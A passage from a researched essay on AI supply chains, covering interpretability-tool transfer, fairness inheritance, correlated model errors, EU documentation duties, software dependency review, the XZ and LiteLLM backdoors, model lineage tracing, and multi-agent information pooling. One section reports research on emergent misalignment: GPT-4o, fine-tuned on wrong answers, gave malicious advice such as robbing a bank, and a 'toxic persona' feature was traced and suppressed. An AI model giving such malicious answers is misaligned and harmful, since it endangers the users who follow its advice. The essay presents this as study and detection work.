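| Ordinary questions from nine fields | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus similar tasks from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| The same, plus prompts from the task itself | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, yet the ARC tool hardly worked with that map, and the uncertainty around the 16 percent includes zero. The tool reads a question followed by a possible answer, and the map had seen only questions. Armstrong and colleagues show that, in any direction of activity, the map keeps a share

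$$\frac{s}{s+\lambda}$$

of the tool, where $s$ measures how much the fitting prompts vary in that direction and $\lambda$ is a constant that prevents overfitting. With $\lambda = 1$, a direction with $s = 99$ keeps 99 percent of its part of the tool, and one with $s = 0.25$ keeps 20 percent. Combining these shares gives a coverage score, which needs no labelled answers from the second model and tracked recovery over more than 16,000 runs.

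The coverage score measures something like a context assumption in a contract, because a tool carries over only for the kinds of input on which someone has matched the models. Unlike most written assumptions, the score can be calculated in advance. Calculating it and fitting the map require access to the activity inside both models, which a firm that rents a closed model does not have. A borrowed tool that works is evidence that the two models represent correct answers in matching ways, but they may still reach those answers by different steps.

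### Narrow training with broad effects

All these tests concern tools for interpreting a model. An employer wants to know how the product will behave, and fine-tuning can change behaviour in ways that tests of the foundation model don't reveal. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after it was fine-tuned on insecure code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

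Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers from one field at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to get money. Models trained on correct answers did not change in this way. When the researchers mixed right and wrong answers, the effect appeared once a quarter of the health answers, or three quarters of the code, were wrong.

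The firm that owns the hiring tool's scoring model could accidentally cause something similar by training the model on data with many wrong assessments. Neither safety tests on the foundation model nor tests of the scoring model that covered only job applications would show it.

Knowledge of the original model was still useful after the bad fine-tuning. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activity as it processed some of its original training text. They ran it on the model before and after fine-tuning and looked for features that had become more active. They then strengthened each of the 1,000 leading candidates in the original model to see whether it caused malicious answers. Weakening the ten features with the strongest effect reduced malicious answers in the fine-tuned models.

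The strongest feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that training on wrong answers made it more likely to do so in any context. The feature's activity separated every misaligned model in the study from the others. It also rose when only 5 percent of the training answers were wrong, a level at which the behaviour tests still found no misalignment.

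In this case the explanation used terms from the foundation model, but someone had to compare that model with the fine-tuned one to discover which terms applied. The researchers acknowledge that their task was easier than a real audit because they already knew what behaviour they were looking for, it was easy to reproduce, and the fine-tuning was brief, so the two models were still similar inside. They expect that longer training may require other tools.

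### Fairness that a descendant can undo

A maker may also build a desirable property into a foundation model and hope that descendants inherit it. In the second case study of their work on AI supply chains, Hopkins and colleagues tested this with fairness. They model fine-tuning as keeping the base model's features and choosing new weights for them:

$$f_p(x) = \sum_i \phi_i(x)\,w_i, \qquad f_v(x) = \sum_i \phi_i(x)\,r_i,$$

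where $f_p$ is the base model, $f_v$ its descendant and $\phi_i$ the features. If the base model treats men and women alike because its weights make two features cancel out, a descendant with other weights can easily bring the difference back.

Their theorem describes what this costs. Let $\varepsilon_p$ be the largest effect that a protected attribute has on the base model's output, and $\varepsilon_v$ its largest effect on the descendant's. The descendant's developer may care about a different attribute, whose remaining effect is $\eta_v$. Then

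$$\frac{\varepsilon_v}{\varepsilon_p}\,C_5 \;\le\; \lVert r \rVert \;\le\; \eta_v\, C_6,$$

where $\lVert r \rVert$ is the overall size of the new weights. Undoing the base model's fairness makes the ratio on the left large, which requires large weights. Large weights are possible only if $\eta_v$ is large too, so the developer has to accept more unfairness by its own measure. The constants $C_5$ and $C_6$ depend on the weights and features, so the inequality shows that a trade-off exists but not how severe it is for a given product.

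Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to tell land birds from water birds in photographs, with the background, land or water, serving as the protected attribute. They trained base models with penalties of different strengths for unfairness, then made descendants by retraining only the final layer with separate unfairness penalties. The stronger the penalty on the base model, the more accuracy its descendants lost for a given level of fairness. This loss depended more on the fairness measure chosen for the base model than on the one chosen for the descendant.

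A firm that fine-tunes a model therefore cannot assume that a property of the base model has survived, or that it has disappeared without effect. It has to measure both accuracy and fairness, because testing only one may miss lasting effects of the earlier choice. The experiment used a small image model and a single dataset. Developers who retrain every layer can also change the features themselves, which may make earlier choices easier to undo.

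### What survives which change

The evidence is uneven across the ways in which developers alter and use a model:

| Change | Known to survive | Lost or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Quantising | Probes and answer-scoring tools work in models with 4-bit weights | Tsatsos and Armstrong and colleagues report no comparison of one model before and after |
| Instruction tuning | Most dictionaries of features; probes for harmful requests | Dictionaries for Gemma v1 2B and for the deepest layer tested in Dream-7B |
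| Narrow fine-tuning | Overall activity; enough features to trace a fault afterwards | Behaviour on unrelated questions; fairness; which features are active |
| Distilling | The order in which probes rank harmful and harmless requests | The exact direction that the probes read; whether dictionaries still fit |
| Merging | No direct evidence | Laufer and colleagues left merged models out of their comparison of relatives |
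| Adding prompts, retrieval or tools | The weights, and therefore any account of how the network responds to a given input | Whether the new inputs resemble those on which somebody checked the account |

The hopeful argument looks strongest in the last row, where the model is identical to its ancestor, but the added prompts and tools still determine which inputs the model receives. Most products built on a foundation model change it in several of these ways at once, whereas each of these experiments tested one change at a time.

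### Errors that descendants share

What descendants inherit from an ancestor may include faults that nobody has found. Copies of one model can fail on mostly the same tasks, as the experiment with Mistral Small showed. Fine-tuned relatives may differ more than exact copies, but even models without a common ancestor can share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models guessing at random, independently, among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models with the same maker or architecture had more errors in common, and so did larger and more accurate models, even from different makers.

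Suppose ten employers each use a tool that wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If all ten tools are built on one model and make identical errors, the chance is one in ten. Each employer would see the same error rate in both cases, so no employer would find the problem by testing its own tool.

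Shared errors also make agreement between studies weaker evidence for an explanation. If five teams study five descendants of one model and all conclude that a certain feature detects harmful requests, they may all have misread the same signal. A sixth team could provide stronger evidence by testing the explanation on a model with a different ancestor, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest that even that test is less independent than it looks.

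### What model makers in the EU must tell their customers

Firms that build on a model need information that only its maker has. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to supply some of it. They must keep documentation up to date and give it to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems, so that those companies can understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own duties under the Act.

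Annex XII sets out the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is for, the kinds of system it can go into, and the rules for acceptable use
- its release date, means of distribution and licence
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the software versions, tools and instructions that a company needs to integrate it, and how it works with outside hardware or software
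- the type and origin of the data for training, testing and validation, and how the maker selected them

This would help the hiring tool's owners answer some of the questions above. If the extractor and the scoring model have the same ancestor, their documentation should make that easy to see. Information about the data's origin might show that the maker used few scanned documents. But the list includes no test results, known failures or findings about how the model works inside. The stated aim of Article 53 is for customers to understand the model's limits, so a customer could argue that it needs this information too. The maker could reply that the Act also protects trade secrets.

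Makers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Many model families on Hugging Face therefore fall outside it, even though model cards there get shorter from a parent model to the models derived from it.

The duty may also stop when a model changes. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that alters somebody else's model normally takes on a model maker's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of car advice uses a tiny fraction of that, so Article 53 would not require the company that fine-tuned the model to document the change, and the original maker's documentation could not describe it.

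## Reviewing open-source dependencies one at a time

Besides models, an AI product contains a large amount of ordinary software that its seller did not write. Much of it comes as open-source packages, which anyone can download, read and build on. The packages a product needs in order to work are its dependencies. The developers choose the direct dependencies themselves. Indirect dependencies are the packages that those packages need, and so on. For example, the text-recognition firm behind the hiring tool might install a package that opens PDF files, and that package might need another one to decompress data. The firm may never have heard of the second package, even though it runs whenever a compressed CV arrives.

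The number of such packages soon exceeds what one team can read. Mozilla's Firefox browser has 406 outside packages, according to *Cargo Vet*, the manual for Mozilla's checking tool. Mozilla admits that even large, wealthy companies often do not review every line, because doing so would take away the convenience of using other people's code. In *Trusting code in the wild*, Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 285 developers who use the programming language Rust. Only 24 percent often reviewed a dependency before adding or updating it, while 51 percent often considered the reputation of its contributors.

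Most users therefore trust that the package's maintainers, or someone else, have read the code. Hardwig's physicists also trusted work they had not checked, but they knew who had done it. A user of a package usually doesn't know who reviewed it, or whether anyone did.

### How much code a second person has seen

Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, measured how often there was a reviewer to trust. A package usually exists in two places. Its developers work on the source code in a public repository, often on the website GitHub, and upload finished releases to a registry, from which users install them. The two copies need not match. For each update, their tool, Depdive, takes these steps:

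1. It downloads the old and new releases from the registry.
2. It finds the version of the repository behind each release, using labels (tags) that the maintainers attach.
3. It sets aside any files and lines that appear in the release but not in the repository.
4. It traces each remaining changed line to the commit, or saved change, that introduced it.
5. It looks for evidence that somebody other than the author reviewed or accepted that commit.

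Code-review coverage is then

$$\frac{\text{changed lines that passed through review}}{\text{changed lines that the tool can trace to a commit}}.$$

Imtiaz and Williams applied the tool to the latest ten updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries, using data from late 2021. It could analyse 24,944 updates, about 74 percent of those they selected.

| Registry | Updates with at least one untraceable file | Median coverage of an update | Packages with every update fully reviewed |
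|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 1.9% | 42.9% | 11.9% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 34.7% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| PyPI (Python) | 34.3% | 52.7% | 20.8% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 6.0% | 31.0% | 3.4% |
| All four | 20.1% | 27.2% | 9.0% |

Overall, 11.0 percent of updates had been fully reviewed, 52.5 percent partly, and 36.5 percent not at all. The researchers noticed that maintainers often review contributions from outsiders but not their own.

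An untraceable file is usually harmless. The core of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, for instance, is written in another programming language, so its Python release contains compiled files that have no exact counterpart in the repository. But the tool can't distinguish a harmless compiled file from a malicious one, and it leaves both out of the coverage figure. An update could therefore score 100 percent and still contain a file that nobody has reviewed.

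The figure is imprecise in other ways too. About 40 percent of the commits that the tool counted as reviewed had no recorded review on GitHub. The tool counted them only because a different account had accepted or saved the change, and that account's owner might not have read it. Some commits without a review changed only documentation, or copied a change that somebody had reviewed elsewhere. The npm figures may also be too low, because the tool could trace only part of the code in many npm packages.

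Later studies used slightly different measures. Hamer and colleagues found that somebody other than the author had reviewed 52.6 percent of 109,512 commits to popular Rust packages. That is higher than the table's median for Rust, but it counts commits instead of lines and covers October 2020 to October 2022, which overlaps with the table's period. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) rated the intensity of review as high or very high in 48 percent of mature Java projects and low in about 26 percent. Neither result shows whether coverage has improved since 2021.

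### Releases that differ from their source

Attackers have exploited the gap between repository and release. In March 2024, a developer investigating why remote logins had slowed discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a data-compression library that many Linux systems include. Part of the malicious code was in the released archive but not in the public repository, so anyone who read only the repository would have missed it. As Hamer and colleagues note, the backdoor affected SSH, the standard program for remote logins, because SSH depended on the library. Reviewing SSH's own code would not have revealed the backdoor.

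AI software suffered a similar attack on 24 March 2026. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call language models from many companies through one interface. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers uploaded two malicious releases, versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, straight to PyPI, while the source on GitHub stayed clean. The releases collected passwords and access keys and sent them to a server that did not belong to LiteLLM. FutureSearch (2026) found that version 1.82.8 contained a file that ran whenever Python started, even in programs that did not use LiteLLM.

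FutureSearch also found no tag on GitHub for this release. Depdive needs a tag, so it could not have analysed the update. A missing tag would not have proved an attack, because missing tags were the most common reason Depdive failed in 2021, affecting 17 percent of the selected updates.

LiteLLM believes that the attackers got in through Trivy, the security scanner it used on its own software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) likewise traces the attack to an access token exposed by a compromised copy of Trivy. Some people at risk had never chosen LiteLLM, because other packages, such as AI agent frameworks, installed it as an indirect dependency. Users of LiteLLM's official software image were safe because the image specified an exact older version.

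LiteLLM says the malicious releases were available for about 40 minutes, although its advice covers anyone who installed the package during a period of more than five hours. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the package is downloaded over 95 million times a month. That averages about 88,000 downloads every 40 minutes, though some of those would have been of older versions.

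In both attacks, the first sign of trouble was a computer behaving oddly. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, a bug in the malicious LiteLLM code kept starting new processes until a machine crashed. A more careful attacker might have stayed hidden much longer.

Registries have since made it easier to check where a release comes from. According to *SoK: Towards Reproducibility for Software Packages in Scripting Language Ecosystems* (2025), npm since 2023 and PyPI since late 2024 have let developers attach a signed statement of which source and build script produced a release. Users who insisted on such statements could refuse releases that were not built from the expected source, but the statements do not show that anybody reviewed the code. In July 2026, PyPI also stopped accepting new files for releases more than 14 days old (Willison, 2026). That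 protects users who stay on an old version, but it would not have stopped the LiteLLM attackers, who published new versions.

### Sharing the work of auditing

Organisations that need the same packages can divide up the reading. Mozilla's *Securing our Rust supply chain with cargo-vet* announced a tool for this, cargo vet, after Firefox had grown to use almost 400 outside packages with no systematic way to audit them. Firefox, the Rust compiler and a program called wasmtime have 406, 357 and 310 dependencies respectively, and all three share 107 of them. Auditing each shared package once instead of three times would save 214 audits.

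An audit in cargo vet is a short record that a named person has checked a particular version of a package against a particular criterion. The tool has two built-in criteria:

- "Safe to run" means that a developer can run the package on an ordinary computer without surprises, such as the package reading private files.
- "Safe to deploy" also means that the package will not introduce a serious security hole into a finished product.

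Organisations can also write their own criteria, but another organisation's custom criterion has no effect until the importing project states which of its own criteria that criterion corresponds to. This avoids some of the confusion that arises when two teams use the same words differently in a safety case.

The tool rejects new code that lacks a suitable audit. A project can exempt the packages it already uses and shorten the list of exemptions over time. If somebody has audited version 1.2.3, the next auditor can review version 1.2.4 by reading only the changes. In one example in Mozilla's manual, importing another organisation's audits reduces a review of 2,033 lines to one of 17. The auditor must still know enough about the old version to judge whether the changes preserve its safety. After twenty updates, twenty people may each have read a few lines without anyone having read the whole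 current version.

A project can import the audits of organisations it trusts. Google publishes its audits partly because several of its own projects were auditing the same packages. LWN's *Vetting the cargo* explains that if a trusted project has found nothing wrong with a package, others have little reason to repeat the work. Mozilla does not let imports pass through a chain, so a firm that imports a second firm's audits doesn't automatically receive those the second imported from a third. In Hardwig's terms, a project can rely on another's good reasons only directly, so it knows whom it is trusting.

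A project that imports an audit has to trust the auditor. Mozilla acknowledges that "there is no real way to check their work" and advises projects to accept audits only from people they know and trust. Some entries cover a range of releases rather than a particular one. One record in Mozilla's own file approves every release of an audio package that one developer published between May 2019 and April 2024, with a note that he wrote most of the package. Such an entry relies on trust in the publishing process, so somebody who stole the developer's account could have published a malicious release that passed the check.

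Auditors also don't have to check that a package works correctly. For "safe to deploy", they look mainly at the parts of the code that could give an attacker control, and Mozilla says a full review of the logic is unnecessary. A package that attached the wrong dates to a job could still meet the criterion. The criterion covers any "reasonable usage" of the package, and each auditor has to interpret that assumption about context.

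### Packages audited and pairs examined

Suppose a product has 300 packages. One firm has audited 120 of them, another has audited 150, and 60 are on both lists. Together the firms have covered

$$120 + 150 - 60 = 210$$

packages, or 70 percent. But there are $300 \times 299 / 2 = 44{,}850$ pairs of packages, and the firms have examined none of them, because each audit concerned one package on its own.

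A firm that has read both packages in a pair might notice a conflict between them anyway. The first firm has read both packages in 7,140 pairs, and the second in 11,175. These counts share 1,770 pairs, so at least one firm has read both packages in 16,545 pairs, or 37 percent of all pairs. If a third firm audited the remaining 90 packages, every package would have been audited, but the share of pairs read by at least one firm would rise only to 46 percent.

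Most pairs do not need examining, because the two packages never affect each other. This is easier to establish in Rust than in many languages, because Rust prevents most packages from corrupting one another's memory. Mozilla also points out that a package with a narrow interface and no access to files or the network has few ways to harm the rest of a program. This is close to Simon's near-decomposability, with the language keeping interactions between packages weak. Python separates packages much less, as the file that ran in every Python program showed.

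Even in Rust, two packages that both pass every audit can cause a fault through the data they exchange, as the text-recognition service and the extractor did with the two-column CV.

### Tracing where a model came from

Reviewers can at least read the code of a package. A model's weights are millions or billions of numbers that nobody can review line by line, so a firm that adopts a model depends more on knowing its origin. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their software. Only 27.9 percent of the publishers and 31.4 percent of the users had traced a model beyond its immediate parent. They named these obstacles:

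| Obstacle to tracing a model's ancestry | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| The information is scattered across several websites and papers | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| The original model's makers did not document it | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Several overlapping alterations are hard to separate | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| Models lack clear links to the ones they came from | 36.0% | 22.1% |
| No standard format exists for the information | 34.0% | 27.4% |
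| Inconsistent names make models hard to follow | 26.0% | 23.2% |

About 6 percent of the people invited to the survey took part, so the percentages are rough. Respondents mostly checked a model's origin through labels on the website, publications and the maker's reputation. The model itself was inspected by 24 percent of publishers and 14.7 percent of users. When they suspected a flaw in an ancestor model, both groups were more likely to test their own model's behaviour than to trace its ancestry systematically.

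Such builders can miss the interactions that Hopkins and colleagues warn about. In the formal definition, a builder knows its component's ancestors only up to $m$ links upstream, so it can't see interactions between more distant ancestors. For about seven in ten of the survey's respondents, $m$ was at most 1. Such a firm might buy one model to score applicants and another to check the scores, without discovering that both descend from the same foundation model three links back. It would then expect the second model to catch errors that both models may make.

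Builders can also lose control over parts they cannot see. Hopkins and colleagues describe cases in which a supplier's change alters a product and the builder cannot undo the effect by adjusting their own step. For example, if a new version of a text-recognition service drops the headings from a page, the extractor's owner cannot restore them.

Researchers have started to infer ancestry from the models themselves instead of relying on what developers declare. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the weights of two models with those of a third from the same family. Independent fine-tuning runs usually move the weights in unrelated directions, so the directions from a parent to its two children are usually unrelated. The directions from one child to its parent and to its sibling are partly aligned, because both involve undoing that child's own training. For example, if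 a parent is at $(0,0)$ and its children are at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the cosine similarity between the directions to the other two models is 0 from the parent and about 0.71 from either child. The model with the lower value is probably the parent.

On 176 language models from 16 families, this rule picked the right parent in 95.3 percent of decisions. It needs access to the weights, and the user must already know that the two models are parent and child. It can fail if fine-tuning changes the children's weights in similar directions. When the changes are equal in size, it fails once their cosine similarity reaches one half. The correct answers in the test came from developers' declarations, as did Laufer and colleagues' family trees, so the method may share some of the mistakes in those records.

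Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, studied models whose weights are private but whose service reports the probability the model assigns to a given text. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples, and models descended from it tend to inherit the increase. If model A assigns unusually high probability only to a set of summaries, and model B does so for both those summaries and a set of translations, B may be a descendant of A.

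Their main method found the right parent 74 percent of the time when it could use the original training examples, and 56 percent when it had only similar ones. Guessing would succeed about 17 percent of the time in most of the test trees, which had seven models each. The researchers built the trees themselves, included every model in each one, and left out merged models. Real families are much larger and have gaps, so the method would probably do worse on them.

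### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the packages in a product and their versions. A firm needed this kind of list on the day of the LiteLLM attack to find out quickly whether any of its products contained version 1.82.7, perhaps as an indirect dependency. An AI bill of materials also lists a model's origin, training data and dependencies. Ajibode and colleagues report that these bills are not yet widely used and are hard to produce because much of the necessary information is missing. With complete bills, the firm in the example above could see that its scoring and checking models have a common ancestor.

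A bill of materials would not reveal the two-column fault in the hiring tool, because it would list the correct names and versions of the text-recognition service and the extractor but not how one handles the other's output. The employer could add a record of which versions somebody has tested together, and on what kinds of CV. This would show when a supplier's update had created an untested combination, though it would not explain a fault.

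### How much risk a review removes

Developers have good reason to keep reviewing packages one at a time if most failures start in one part. The LiteLLM attackers needed to tamper with only one package, and Mozilla warns that any malicious package can compromise a program. Imtiaz and Williams write that a second reviewer can stop an attacker who has taken over a maintainer's account, or a maintainer who has turned malicious. Hamer and colleagues cite a survey of 134 developers and 17 security experts that ranked review as the best safeguard of its kind, though also one of the most expensive.

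Suppose that 90 of every 100 failures start in a single package and 10 occur only when two packages interact. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the first kind and none of the second, they prevent 72 failures and 28 remain. Interactions cause 10 of those 28, or 36 percent, and further reviews of single packages cannot catch them. None of these studies measures the real shares, and if only half of all failures started in one package, the same reviews would prevent 40 percent.

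The argument is stronger for attacks than for ordinary mistakes. An attacker who can take over one package doesn't need to arrange an interaction between two, but a fault like the one with the two-column CV can arise from an interaction nobody planned.

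## Pooling what different experts know

If each of the four firms behind the hiring tool sent an engineer to a meeting, the engineers could look for faults that reviews of single components miss. Together, the text-recognition engineer and the extractor's engineer know enough to predict what will happen to a two-column CV, but they may still not predict it. Logicians have defined what such a group could know, and psychologists and computer scientists have measured how much of it groups find out.

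### What a group could know

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, describes what people know by the situations they can rule out. Let $p$ be "the service reads straight across columns" and $q$ be "two-column CVs get wrong dates". The text-recognition engineer knows $p$, and the extractor's engineer knows that $p$ implies $q$.

| Situation | Text-recognition engineer | Extractor's engineer |
|---|---|---|
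| $p$ true, $q$ true | Possible | Possible |
| $p$ true, $q$ false | Possible | Ruled out |
| $p$ false, $q$ true | Ruled out | Possible |
| $p$ false, $q$ false | Ruled out | Possible |

Each engineer still considers some situation possible in which $q$ is false, so neither of them knows $q$. Only the top row survives what both of them know, and $q$ is true there. Logicians say that the pair has distributed knowledge of $q$. In general, if $W_i$ is the set of situations that member $i$ considers possible, a group of $n$ members has distributed knowledge of whatever is true throughout

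$$W_1 \cap W_2 \cap \dots \cap W_n.$$

Galimullin and Kuijer (2025), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, stress that the members need only be able to combine what they know. The two engineers therefore have distributed knowledge of the fault even if they never meet. But if nobody had ever run jumbled text through the extractor, nobody would know that $p$ implies $q$, and discussion would not reveal the fault.

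Under the standard definition, a group can also know more than its members could tell each other. Galimullin and Kuijer compare it with a stricter definition, under which members may share only statements in the language of the logic. Suppose one person can rule out one situation and a colleague can rule out another, but no statement in that language distinguishes the two situations. The pair can rule out both under the standard definition but not under the stricter one, because neither can express the difference in that language. *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (2016) calls it a misconception that a group has distributed knowledge of whatever its members could learn by talking.

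Talking can even make a piece of distributed knowledge false. Suppose Ben knows that the extractor has a fault, and Anna knows only that she doesn't know whether it does. Together they have distributed knowledge that the extractor has a fault and that Anna doesn't know it. Once Ben tells her about the fault, the second part is no longer true.

### Hidden profiles

In the classic experiment on how groups pool information, Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of students discuss three candidates for student body president and choose one (*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, 1985). The members of each group had enough information between them to identify the best candidate. In some groups, every member read all of it. In others, the researchers divided the best candidate's strengths among the members so that each member's own information favoured somebody else,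 an arrangement psychologists call a hidden profile. The fully informed groups usually chose the best candidate, and the groups with a hidden profile usually did not.

For example, suppose three reviewers compare two text-recognition services. Service A has six advantages and service B has three. Each reviewer knows all three of B's advantages but only two of A's, a different two for each reviewer. Each counts three advantages for B and two for A, and so prefers B, although together they know all six of A's advantages.

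Discussion may not correct this, because a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each of four members has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up $1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76$ percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a fact that only one member knows. Members then hear the shared facts repeated, which makes those facts seem more important. They also tend to judge new facts by the preference they arrived with, so even a fact that comes up may not change the decision.

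Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups talked far more about information that everyone had than about information that only one member had. By their estimate, groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information.

### Knowing who knows what

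Groups can avoid some of this if their members know whom to ask. In 1985 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues coined the term "transactive memory" for an arrangement in which each member remembers some things and also remembers who knows the rest. The employer's staff, for example, might know nothing about page layouts except that an engineer at the text-recognition firm understands them.

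Agents with different knowledge need to communicate much less if they first share which piece of information is needed. In an experiment in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one language-model agent had a table of yes-or-no decisions for different error codes, and another knew which code had occurred. The agents could send only 64 tokens. When the agent with the table had to send entries without knowing the code, the group answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. When the other agent sent the code first, the group answered all 100 correctly. For small tables, writing the table more compactly removed the difference, because the whole table then fitted into one message.

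A directory of who knows what can be wrong, as it was in 1983, when group theorists wrongly believed that a colleague had dealt with the quasithin case. It can also be too vague, as Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *TeamGym*, where teams of agents solved finance problems. A coordinating agent read a short description of each participant and chose whom to question. The teams did better when everyone spoke in turn, by 17.8 percentage points when each participant had one of the necessary facts and by 31.4 points when one participant had most of them. The coordinator nearly always questioned the right participants, but it asked them about only part of what they knew. In a controlled rerun, the researchers added labels for the topics each chosen participant knew about and an instruction to report on every topic. This reduced the extra disadvantage of having the facts concentrated in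 one participant from 15.5 to 5.9 points.

### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, ICML 2026) turns the hidden-profile experiment into HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks for language models. The researchers wrote three tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 usually solved it when given every fact and usually failed when given only one agent's share.

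In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. All of them know that West City lies across a bridge, that East Town lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

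The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which the villagers can still reach by car. No single fact rules out anything, so a leader who keeps quiet, thinking their fact changes nothing, is making a reasonable mistake.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. On average, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts. The gap was large for every model, and better individual reasoning did not reliably reduce it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1 percent after discussion.

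People also struggled to pool what they knew. Ninety-six participants, in groups of four, did the three tasks that the researchers had written themselves. After a 15-minute chat, 38.5 percent of their answers were right, compared with 60.4 percent when everyone had all the facts from the start. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 23.3 percent when the facts were divided and 73.3 percent when they were not, so it was better than the participants at using a complete set of facts but worse at assembling one.

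Adding agents seemed to make matters worse. The table gives the improvement that discussion brought for GPT-4.1:

| Agents | Tasks | Gain from discussion, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 35 |
| 4 | 58 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 20 |
| 7 | 5 | 1 |

The decline is not steady. Each group size was tested on its own tasks, and only groups of four had more than a handful. We can reasonably conclude that large groups can do very badly, but not that each extra agent lowers performance by a fixed amount.

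To find out where the groups went wrong, the researchers changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks:

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A "secretary" agent sums up each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent must disclose all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Forced disclosure nearly removed the problem, so these models could combine the facts once they had them, but they failed to share them. A secretary can only sum up facts that someone has already shared. In the exchange-then-decide routine, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then sums up the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. The agents don't need to know which of their facts are private, so the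 routine is easy to copy in a real meeting.

The benchmark is limited to cases where the information everyone shares favors the wrong answer. In an ordinary meeting, that information will often favor the right answer, and a group that discusses little else will still decide correctly.

### Newer models and real documents

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 12 models, including some from 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose correctly in 43.1 percent of tasks after ordinary discussion and 95.4 percent with all the facts, so the gap remains wide in at least one recent model. *Consilience* then added a controller that monitors the discussion and decides whether to ask for new evidence, challenge the leading answer or bring in an agent who has said little. With two versions of the controller, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered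 every task correctly. These results may not be comparable with the earlier ones, because the controller's scores are all multiples of one forty-fifth, which suggests that they come from 45 tasks, while the other scores fit the full set of 65.

Park and colleagues used more realistic material from contracts, tax rules, company filings, medical papers and software. For each problem, they identified a set of facts that are each necessary and together sufficient to settle the answer. Across eight models, teams with these facts split among their agents solved 22.9 percentage points fewer problems than a single agent with all of them. When the agents had to find the facts in the original documents, they solved another 19.9 points fewer. An engineer at a meeting about the hiring tool also has to find the relevant facts, because nobody has marked the pages that contain them in the firm's files.

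More contributions can also do harm. On a set of tax problems, some agents had a share of the source documents but none of the necessary facts. The final decision was right 21.2 percent of the time with their messages in the discussion, and 68.9 percent of the time when the researchers deleted those messages and changed nothing else. Requiring everyone to disclose everything may therefore work less well on real files than on HiddenBench, where each agent has a few sentences to disclose.

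A group can also answer correctly without understanding the situation. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents medical and disaster-response cases in which one agent had misleading information. Averaged over models and settings, the groups answered 64.7 percent of the questions correctly. But they scored only 43.1 percent when asked to reconstruct the true facts without the false ones, and they identified the misleading source 14.3 percent of the time. They often answered correctly because the question did not depend on the false information, but a later question might.

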